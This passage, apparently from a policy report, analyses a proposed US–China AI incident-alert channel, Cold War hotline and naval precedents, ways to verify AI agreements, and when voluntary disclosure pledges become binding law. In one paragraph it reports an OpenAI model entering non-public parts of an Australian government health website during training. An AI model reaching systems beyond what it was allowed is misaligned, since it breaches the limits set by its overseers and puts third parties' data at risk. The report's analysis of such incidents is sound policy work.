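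Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment from that interview. The first is that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

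Either version is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and even harder to verify. Both also rest on one official's account in a television interview, which is weaker evidence of what China accepted than a joint text would be.

There is no public confirmation that the promised AI exchange took place in November. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. The governments might count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting lasted an hour, and Trump's opening remarks alone covered Iran, oil shipping, trade and farming, which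 left little time to define an AI incident.

The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to discuss.

### When to send an alert, and who answers

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The public statements leave out the threshold for an alert, the staff who would send and receive it, and what the recipient should do.

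The cargo ship case shows how much the reporting threshold matters. If the channel covered only incidents that cause harm, the United States would have had nothing to report, because the analyst stopped the operation in time. If it also covered near misses, the United States would have had to tell China that it almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, which gives governments a strong reason to prefer the narrower threshold.

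In another case, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American cyber attack. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of its model could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

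However, a government that had deliberately attacked the website could send the same message. Without evidence, such as the model's activity logs, the recipient would have to decide whether to believe it. A government's alert about its own accident is therefore most useful when the recipient can check at least part of it.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn the other, and even California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. An American official could promise in good faith to warn China and then learn about an incident from the news. The Chinese government may get information from its companies more easily, but its officials would still have to decide to pass it on.

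It is also unclear who would answer the line. Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead the dialogue, but they cannot monitor it around the clock. Huxiu says that China has not publicly named an office to run its end, and that the two sides still disagree about who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. It adds that China wants reciprocity and does not want one side to set the definition alone.

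Agreeing on a definition may also be difficult because, according to Lonergan, China sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might consider a foreign chatbot that spreads political criticism a security incident, while Washington might consider it ordinary speech. The same disagreement over the meaning of security has held up a treaty on cyber operations.

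### Proposals for the channel

The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people involved in China's negotiations, who said there had been too little time in September for specifics, so they planned to discuss them in November. The article suggests the governments first agree on how to grade risks, including which behaviour counts as a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

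A penalty for silence is unusual in a confidence-building measure because it would bring the channel closer to a binding agreement. Enforcing it would also require a way to discover incidents that a government had kept quiet. 玉渊谭天 wants other countries to have a say too. It quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks California could build trust with China first, while the federal government moves slowly. California law already defines a critical safety incident, though narrowly.

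American proposals are mostly more modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wants shared criteria for when to notify the other side and a common understanding of how to respond, because otherwise one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

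The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would extend the dialogue from incidents to safety testing, where the theory of racing most supports disclosure.

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel do not amount to arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. She thinks the fairer test is whether they reduce secrecy and make accidental escalation less likely. The channel could pass that test even if both countries keep racing, but only if officials use it, and they have not always used earlier channels.

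### Hotlines and naval agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It was a teletype rather than a telephone, so each side could write in its own language and the recipient had time to translate and think. The agreement described the equipment and cable route in detail but specified only that the link was for use "in time of emergency".

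That vagueness did little harm, because the leaders themselves could decide what counted as an emergency. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American carrier aircraft took off to help it. Washington used the link to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft and check the explanation against what they saw. By contrast, if an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may see the intrusion but not who or what directed it.

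A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for an AI incident channel. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The duty was legally binding, and whether it applied depended on the incident's possible consequences. But each government judged for itself whether an incident qualified, and the other had no right to inspect the weapon.

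The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with more routine dangers. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships had repeatedly harassed each other, and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to use agreed signals. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop.

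The agreement had advantages that an AI channel lacks. Both crews could see what had happened and often photographed it, and both navies wanted to protect their own sailors. The rules were specific enough that an officer could tell whether someone had broken them, and the officers who reviewed the incidents understood ships.

The United States and China have a weaker record. They agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety, but the agreement contained no rules for encounters at sea or in the air. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing, and China held them for 11 days. American diplomats said Chinese officials did not return their calls in the first hours. The countries added voluntary rules for encounters in 2014, but China suspended the maritime talks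 in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

The defence telephone link that the two countries set up in 2008 has had the same problem. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. The equipment worked, but Chinese leaders did not want to talk on American terms while they were angry. Chinese analysts have long objected that crisis channels encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so.

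| Channel | When governments should use it | Legal status | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | "In time of emergency" | Memorandum between governments | Leaders used it in several crises |
| US–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | After an incident that might detonate a weapon and risk war | Legally binding | Little public evidence of use |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | After dangerous encounters, and at yearly reviews | Legally binding | Fewer dangerous encounters |
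| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | At regular meetings | Agreement to consult | China suspended them from 2022 to 2024 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | When either side asks for a call | No duty to answer | China refused calls at tense moments |

This record suggests that legal force mattered less than whether both governments wanted the channel to work. The Soviet hotline had no defined threshold and still proved useful, while China could decline calls on the defence link without breaking any rule. Unlike a phone call, an AI alert can be sent without needing an immediate reply, so the recipient could read it even if its leaders were refusing to speak to the sender.

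### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It was politically binding, and it came with regular ministerial talks and a hotline for cyber crime cases.

The pledge had some advantages over the new AI channel. It prohibited a particular kind of conduct, and the United States was threatening sanctions at the time. Private security companies could also detect many intrusions on their customers' networks without help from either government. In 2016 one of these companies, FireEye, reported that intrusions by groups it suspected of being Chinese had fallen sharply. However, the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Reforms in the Chinese armed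 forces and earlier American criminal charges may have contributed, and some hackers may have become harder to detect.

By late 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, which China denied. The pledge may have reduced hacking for a time, but it did not last once relations worsened.

### What a binding agreement would have to verify

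Under a legally binding duty to report AI incidents, governments would need to verify that the alerts they receive are accurate and that no incidents go unreported. The second is harder, because an AI accident may leave nothing for other countries to detect, whereas the Chernobyl accident released a radioactive cloud that they could.

Limits on AI development would be easier to verify in one respect. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which someone has to make, sell and install. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require countries to declare these chips and keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors could then check a random sample of serial numbers.

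Inspectors could detect a fairly small diversion of chips without examining every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, to a hidden site. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being at its registered location, so the probability that inspectors find at least one missing chip in *n* checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63 per cent for 100 checks and 95 per cent for 300.

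A diversion of that size could still matter. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Sampling also misses chips that never entered the register, such as smuggled ones or those a country makes for itself. As China builds more of its own chips, American companies' sales records cover a smaller share of what it has. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop domestic ones, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

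Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, so inspectors would also need evidence from inside data centres. A developer could keep sealed records of a training run and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check whether the results match. Devices could also record the traffic between chips, since large training runs need much more communication than many other tasks. Both methods would have to keep the model's weights and training data secret from the inspectors' government, or they would create the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

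Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined these options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and identified six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually use these approaches to check rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

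Governments may also distrust the tools for verifying an agreement. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips it sold to China, after American politicians proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A feature that shows the United States where a chip is would help verify an agreement, but China could reasonably see it as surveillance.

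Staff are probably the best source of evidence about incidents, because they may know about an accident that no chip counter could detect. Suppose each person who knows about a concealed incident has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If 20 know, it is 18 per cent. In the earlier testing example, a checker had to catch more than two-thirds of forgeries to deter them without a fine, so 200 potential informants would be enough and 20 would not. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since fear of prison could silence everyone at once.

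Employees have reason to fear punishment for reporting an AI accident to the other country's government. California protects some employees who report dangers to American authorities, but a Chinese engineer who told the United States about an accident could be charged with espionage, and so could an American who told China. A binding agreement would have to name a body that staff from both countries could lawfully contact, and both governments would have to promise not to punish staff for contacting it.

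| Method | What it could show | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | In use, but cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a country has bought | Partial, and weaker for smuggled or domestic chips |
| Random checks of serial numbers | Whether declared chips have moved | Technically simple, but no agreement gives foreign inspectors access |
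| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a developer described the run honestly | Research, with no agreed system between states |
| Monitoring devices and chip security | What kind of work the chips are doing | Some components exist, but none that both governments trust |
| Evaluators inside companies | Incidents, safeguards and rates of progress | At Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits on publication |
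| Protected reporting by staff | Incidents that a company or government conceals | In some domestic laws, but with no channel to a rival government |

An incident agreement might not need most of these methods at first. The two governments could agree to keep the activity logs of any system involved in an incident and let a joint technical team examine an agreed part of them. This would help each government judge the other's alerts. It would not help with unreported incidents, so it could not replace protected reporting.

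### Doubts about the channel

Sceptics point out that the two countries are still trying to hold back each other's AI industries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks, a claim that makes it hard to reassure China about AI.

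The United States also accuses Chinese companies of theft. According to Huxiu, three American government bodies alleged on 8 September that six Chinese AI companies had copied American technology through distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. China responded to the accusation but went ahead with the talks. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda. Separating these subjects has helped the dialogue survive, but it also leaves some of the main reasons for mistrust unaddressed.

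Each side suspects the other of wanting talks for its own advantage. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that China was getting ahead, and expected tighter controls to follow. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials support the talks because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade doubters in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to disclose less. The Soviet Union's allies had the same suspicion about Western requests for fuller notices of military exercises.

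Trump's position limits how far the channel can develop. When he and Xi agreed on it in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he has argued that slowing AI development would help China catch up. His administration also opposes global rules. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

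A channel between two governments doesn't conflict with that position, because each keeps full control over what it says. A binding agreement with inspections probably would, because the United States would have to open American data centres to inspectors who answer partly to Beijing, or to the kind of international body Kratsios rejected, and China would have to do the same.

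## Why some commitments became binding

The US–China alert channel could become a binding agreement with inspections only if both governments wanted one, and neither seems to. But governments have given legal force to promises to report nuclear accidents, exports of hazardous chemicals and satellite launches. American states and the European Union have written parts of the AI companies' pledges into law. Promises to announce military exercises, declare biological laboratories and restrain cyber attacks still have no legal force after a decade or more.

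### Why governments start with informal texts

In a 1991 article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2007), the political scientist Charles Lipson gives four reasons why governments may prefer an informal agreement to a treaty. They may want to avoid a visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate, or agree quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a deal within days, so they settled the main terms in an exchange of messages. Washington kept the removal of American missiles from Turkey even less formal because it was too sensitive to put in writing.

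In Lipson's account, the form of an agreement depends more on how quickly its subject changes than on how important the subject is. Oil-exporting countries set their production quotas informally because the market shifts quickly. The superpowers usually wrote their arms agreements as treaties because each side could estimate its gains and losses over the treaty's lifetime. Weapons took years to build, and satellites could observe them. AI models change in months and are much harder to observe, which favours informal agreements.

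Lipson calls the phrase "binding agreement" a misleading hyperbole in international affairs, because no court can force a state to keep its word the way it can force a company. A treaty mainly increases the damage to a state's reputation if it breaks its promise. How much this deters the state depends on whether others would notice the breach and whether the state cares what they think.

Informal promises are easier for governments to abandon, but they can also be easier to revise. Governments revised the informal European rules on military exercises several times without asking any parliament to ratify them, whereas the updated CFE Treaty failed for lack of ratification.

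Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, took a similar view in 2000. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises their argument that states tend to choose binding law when they have much to gain from cooperating and much to lose if others cheat. They tend to choose softer texts when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult or the gains are unequal.

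Abbott and Snidal also described three ways for cooperation to grow. Governments can add detail to a general treaty, bring more countries into a small agreement, or turn a non-binding text into a binding one. But they thought soft law was often preferable in its own right, so a commitment that stays voluntary has not necessarily failed.

### Treaties that ask for little

Making a commitment legally binding may also change little. In another article in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond to scholars who had found that states usually obey treaties without any threat of punishment. Those scholars blamed most breaches on unclear rules, weak administration or unexpected events, and recommended technical help and more transparency.

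Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but argue that this is because most treaties are shallow, meaning they require little that states would not have done anyway. For example, the superpowers obeyed bans on placing certain weapons in space, on the seabed and in Antarctica, but neither had affordable plans for major weapons there. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

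A model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent illustrates why deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Under the model's assumed values, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The same reasoning applies to disclosure. A company that already publishes its test results has little reason to evade a law requiring it to do so, but a law that made it reveal valuable secrets would need much heavier penalties.

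Rules on oil pollution from tankers show how enforcement can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, even though the tanks were expensive.

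The biological weapons declarations provide some evidence for both views. The rise in returns after UN training suggests that many governments lacked staff or knowledge rather than goodwill. But the Soviet Union submitted untruthful returns, which training would not have prevented.

### Soft law that competes with binding rules

Most research on hardening treats soft law as either an alternative to binding law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states also use each to undermine the other. They say the two tend to reinforce each other only when powerful states agree, and that earlier studies drew too many of their examples from such cases. On both the ozone layer and foreign bribery, softer texts came first, and firmer treaties followed once European governments supported them.

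When powerful states disagree, each promotes its preferred rules in the forum that suits it best. In the 1990s the United States wanted world trade rules to open foreign markets to its films, and the European Union wanted an exception for culture. European governments adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity in 2000. UNESCO adopted a similar declaration in 2001 and a convention in 2005, which only the United States and Israel opposed. The convention is formally binding but contains few real obligations. States turned the declaration into a convention mainly to counterbalance the trade rules.

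The American position on autonomous weapons may reflect the same strategy. In September 2026, the United States proposed a voluntary exchange of information, which could be useful but would also give opponents of a treaty an alternative to support.

### Six conditions

These theories and the case histories suggest six conditions that might help a voluntary disclosure to become binding:

1. A shock causes harm across borders, which makes governments want to act quickly.
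2. Outsiders can detect silence, so a party that fails to report risks its reputation.
3. A draft text is already in use, which makes negotiations shorter.
4. The disclosure spares what the parties most want to hide.
5. The few parties that matter accept a binding rule.
6. An authority can impose the rule on those who do not accept it.

The table applies them to nine cases. It treats the AI company pledges and the laws based on them as one case, and the UN talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons as another. Where no binding rule exists, the entries refer to the rule governments considered or would need.

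| Case | Shock | Detectable silence | Draft in use | Secrets spared | Key parties accept | Authority | Binding now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical exports | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Satellite launches | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI company pledges | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | In part |
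| Military exercises | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Biological declarations | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cyber and autonomous weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| AI capability figures | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| US–China AI channel | No | No | No | Undecided | No | No | No |

### Shocks, detection and draft texts

A shock clearly led to a binding rule only in the nuclear case, and three of the other entries for shocks are open to dispute. The Bhopal disaster, which Hough links to the pesticide code, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk each caused harm in only one country. The NotPetya attack crossed borders, but no comparable event has involved autonomous weapons, so the entry is "partly".

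Even if all three disputed cases count as shocks, shocks do not distinguish the commitments that became binding from those that did not. Two of the four that became binding would have had a shock, as would two of the five that did not. Shocks seem to affect how quickly a commitment becomes binding more than whether it does. The nuclear convention followed Chernobyl within months, whereas the chemical and satellite schemes took over a decade to become treaties.

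Whether outsiders can detect a failure to report is a slightly better guide to which commitments became binding, but not a reliable one. Outsiders could detect radioactive clouds, satellites and large troop movements, yet only the rules on the first two became law. A chemical ban is usually public, but poorer importing countries often lacked the staff to look for one. Anyone can notice that an AI company has not published a system card, but few can tell whether it has hidden an accident. Security firms detect some cyber attacks, while the software that lets a drone choose its own target may leave no outward sign. Detection probably affects compliance more than it affects whether a commitment becomes binding, as the ruthenium cloud suggests.

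Negotiators had draft texts both for the commitments that became binding and for those that did not. In the chemical case, they could draw on a lot of material from the voluntary procedure. The FAO's council authorised talks in 1994 and UNEP's in 1995, according to *Rotterdam Convention on certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides in international trade* (2015). The papers listed on the Rotterdam Convention website for the first session included a review of how the voluntary procedure had worked. But governments had also filed biological declarations for eight years before they began negotiating the failed protocol.

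The nuclear entry is marked "partly" because the 1985 guidelines existed but governments had hardly used them. The cyber norms and the autonomous weapons principles are also marked "partly" because they contain little about disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged capability figures without agreeing on a common measure, and the US–China channel has no published definition of an incident.

### Secrets, consent and authority

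The clearest difference between the commitments that became binding and those that did not is whether the binding rule let parties withhold what they most wanted to hide. All four that became binding allowed this. The nuclear convention made reporting of weapons accidents optional, satellite operators could describe a spy satellite in a few vague words, AI companies may redact trade secrets, and chemical exporters did not have to reveal how they made their products. The dispute over asbestos shows that parties can find even a public warning label too burdensome, but the chemicals treaty was already in force by then.

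The biological protocol would have allowed visits to defence laboratories and commercial plants. Checking compliance with a cyber treaty could expose a state's best tools for attack and defence. Rules on autonomous weapons would go beyond disclosure by limiting the weapons themselves. A duty to publish figures on unreleased models would make AI companies reveal what they guard most closely. The entry for the US–China channel is undecided because it depends on which incidents the two governments must report.

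Notice of military exercises is the exception. The main powers accepted the Stockholm rules, which protected sensitive sites, but only as a politically binding text, not a legally binding one. Lipson's reasons probably explain this, since the politically binding text was easy to revise and already allowed inspections that no state could refuse.

Acceptance by the key parties also separates the groups quite well, but this is less informative than it looks. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so acceptance is almost part of the outcome for treaties. Acceptance also depends on what an agreement says. For example, the exception for weapons accidents probably helped win American support for the nuclear convention. Treating secrecy and acceptance as separate causes therefore overstates the evidence.

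SB 53 is rated "partly" because AI companies were divided over it, but California did not need every developer's consent. Opponents could weaken the bill but not veto it, whereas a single state can veto a listing under the Rotterdam Convention. The chemical case is also rated "partly" on authority, because the European Community had already imposed the procedure on its own exporters. Legislatures have similar power over AI capability figures, which are rated "partly" accepted because only two companies have exchanged them.

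Secrecy and consent thus explain more of the pattern than shocks or draft texts do. This also supports the argument by Downs and colleagues about shallow treaties. Governments most readily make a disclosure legally binding when it places little burden on the parties, and such a disclosure may change little, as with satellite registration.

### How much nine cases can show

Nine cases are too few to test six conditions. Even if each condition is scored only yes or no, there are 64 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. A condition could also match the outcomes by chance. If its score in each case were decided by a coin toss, it would match at least eight of the nine outcomes about 2 per cent of the time. With six such conditions, the chance that at least one would match that well is 11 per cent.

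The real risk is greater, because anyone who draws conditions from these histories already knows how they ended, and that knowledge can influence both the choice of conditions and the scores. The choice of cases may also be biased, because voluntary schemes that quietly disappeared are harder to find than those that became treaties or collapsed publicly. The cases also leave out treaties with no voluntary forerunner, such as the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Shaffer and Pollack's complaint about earlier research also applies here.

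The exchange of AI capability figures and the US–China channel are also only weeks or months old, too recent to count as failures. The voluntary schemes for chemicals and satellites had not become binding at a similar age either. If the exchange and the channel are excluded, only three cases remain that did not become binding, and one is the exception on secrecy.

### Whether voluntary pledges delay binding rules

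Voluntary pledges could also make binding rules less likely. In 2026 the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argued that there are now so many AI declarations that each new one matters less, much as printing too much money makes each note worth less. Audiences tire of hearing that every summit is historic. Companies keep signing because signing has no drawbacks for them and refusing looks bad. Politicians can present the activity as progress, while campaigners spend time drafting principles that they could have spent pressing for laws.

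Floridi does not object to all soft law. He distinguishes texts that lead towards binding rules from those that replace them, and suggests four signs of the former:

- an expiry date or a scheduled review
- an explicit plan for a binding text, with a timetable
- duties for identifiable actors
- monitoring or reporting

He argues that a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law. He puts the government declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi in this group. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's principles, which have a peer-review system and influenced the EU's AI Act.

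The AI company pledges do better on Floridi's test than the summit declarations. The White House text named the companies and was meant to last until regulation replaced it, and the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. California turned parts of these commitments into law about two years after the first companies signed. The 1985 nuclear guidelines do worse because they offered advice to neighbouring states in general and set no timetable for a treaty. Yet the Chernobyl accident led states to base a treaty on them. Floridi's test may show what drafters intend, but it would not have predicted that outcome.

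In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua takes a more favourable view of soft law. He traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. He also argues that non-binding preparatory work shaped the Council of Europe's AI convention. This is good evidence that voluntary texts supply the content of later laws, but it does not show that they made those laws come sooner.

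Floridi, who was a member of the EU group, accepts that the group's work contributed to the Act. He doubts that declarations between states will become binding in the same way, because the European Union could legislate and no comparable global body exists. He and Pasqua therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Soft law has led to binding AI rules mainly where a legislature could adopt them.

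In June 2026, the White House chose a voluntary testing scheme over a compulsory one. This is the clearest case in which a pledge may have displaced a rule, but opposition to regulation may explain both the voluntary scheme and the lack of a rule.

The evidence is somewhat better that pledges limit what laws later require. SB 53 stayed close to what the leading companies already did and became law, while the governor vetoed SB 1047, which went well beyond those practices. A pledge may give legislators a starting point and make anything stricter look unreasonable. But industry lobbying could have produced the same result even if nobody had signed a pledge, so these cases do not show that voluntary pledges delay binding rules.

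### Prospects under domestic law

Legislatures can require disclosure without every company's consent, so in domestic law the other conditions mainly affect how demanding the rules are. Binding rules have gone furthest on safety testing, where several laws already require companies to publish or submit information. The next step is independent audits. Auditors would see more than the public does, so companies have a reason to resist them. The Illinois law will test whether audits can work without exposing trade secrets.

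Incident reporting is now the commitment most likely to become stricter. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of shock that was missing when earlier AI laws were written, and even OpenAI now wants a broader definition of an incident. Legislators can borrow wording from New York's original bill. Detecting accidents would remain the weak point unless employees or outside assessors could report them too.

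The prospects for binding commitments to disclose AI capabilities depend on who receives the information. A law requiring companies to describe their released models would change little, because they already do so. For unreleased models, companies might accept confidential reports to a regulator that go beyond the risk summaries California requires. A duty to publish the details would face more resistance and, according to the theory of racing, might also lead close rivals to speed up development.

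Under the tanker rules, a port can detain a ship that lacks a certificate. A regulator could enforce such duties in a similar way, by letting a company release a powerful model only after it files a complete test report. The regulator could easily check that a report exists, but would need access to the company's evidence to check that it is true.

### Prospects for agreements between states

No authority can impose an AI treaty on the United States or China. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) thought both were reluctant to accept rules that limit their sovereignty, but suggested that a sudden jump in capabilities, a shift in world politics or a serious AI incident might change their position. Capabilities have since risen sharply and no treaty has followed, so a jump alone may not be enough.

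Incident notification is the most plausible subject for a binding agreement, because both governments have already accepted a channel for it. But if a serious accident happened tomorrow, negotiators would have no agreed text comparable to the nuclear guidelines. Drafting a definition of an incident now would be useful even if neither government wanted a treaty yet. The nuclear precedent suggests that both would try to exclude military systems.

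A treaty on safety testing could begin with the United States and China exchanging test methods, which Bessent already expects them to do. Sharing test results for commercial models might require little change from the United States, because its leading developers already publish many of their results. China would probably have to require its companies to disclose more. Neither government is likely to disclose how well its military AI performs in tests, so the treaty would leave out much of what each side fears.

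Commitments to disclose capabilities have the weakest prospects of becoming binding, since states want to protect their capabilities and outsiders cannot easily observe them. Baker mentions the more limited option of notifying other governments before training an advanced model. Like notice of a military exercise, this would announce an activity without revealing everything about it. Satellites and power data could help others detect a very large unannounced training run. But a notice rule based on computing power could miss some advanced models, as California's threshold may.

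A small agreement would be easier to reach than a global one. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement on chemical weapons in 1990, three years before the worldwide convention. He warns that countries left out of an AI agreement might see it as illegitimate, since its failures could harm them too. The founding parties could invite others to join later. They could also let the agreement expire after a few years unless they renewed it. Lipson describes this as one way for states to make commitments when they cannot predict how a technology will develop.
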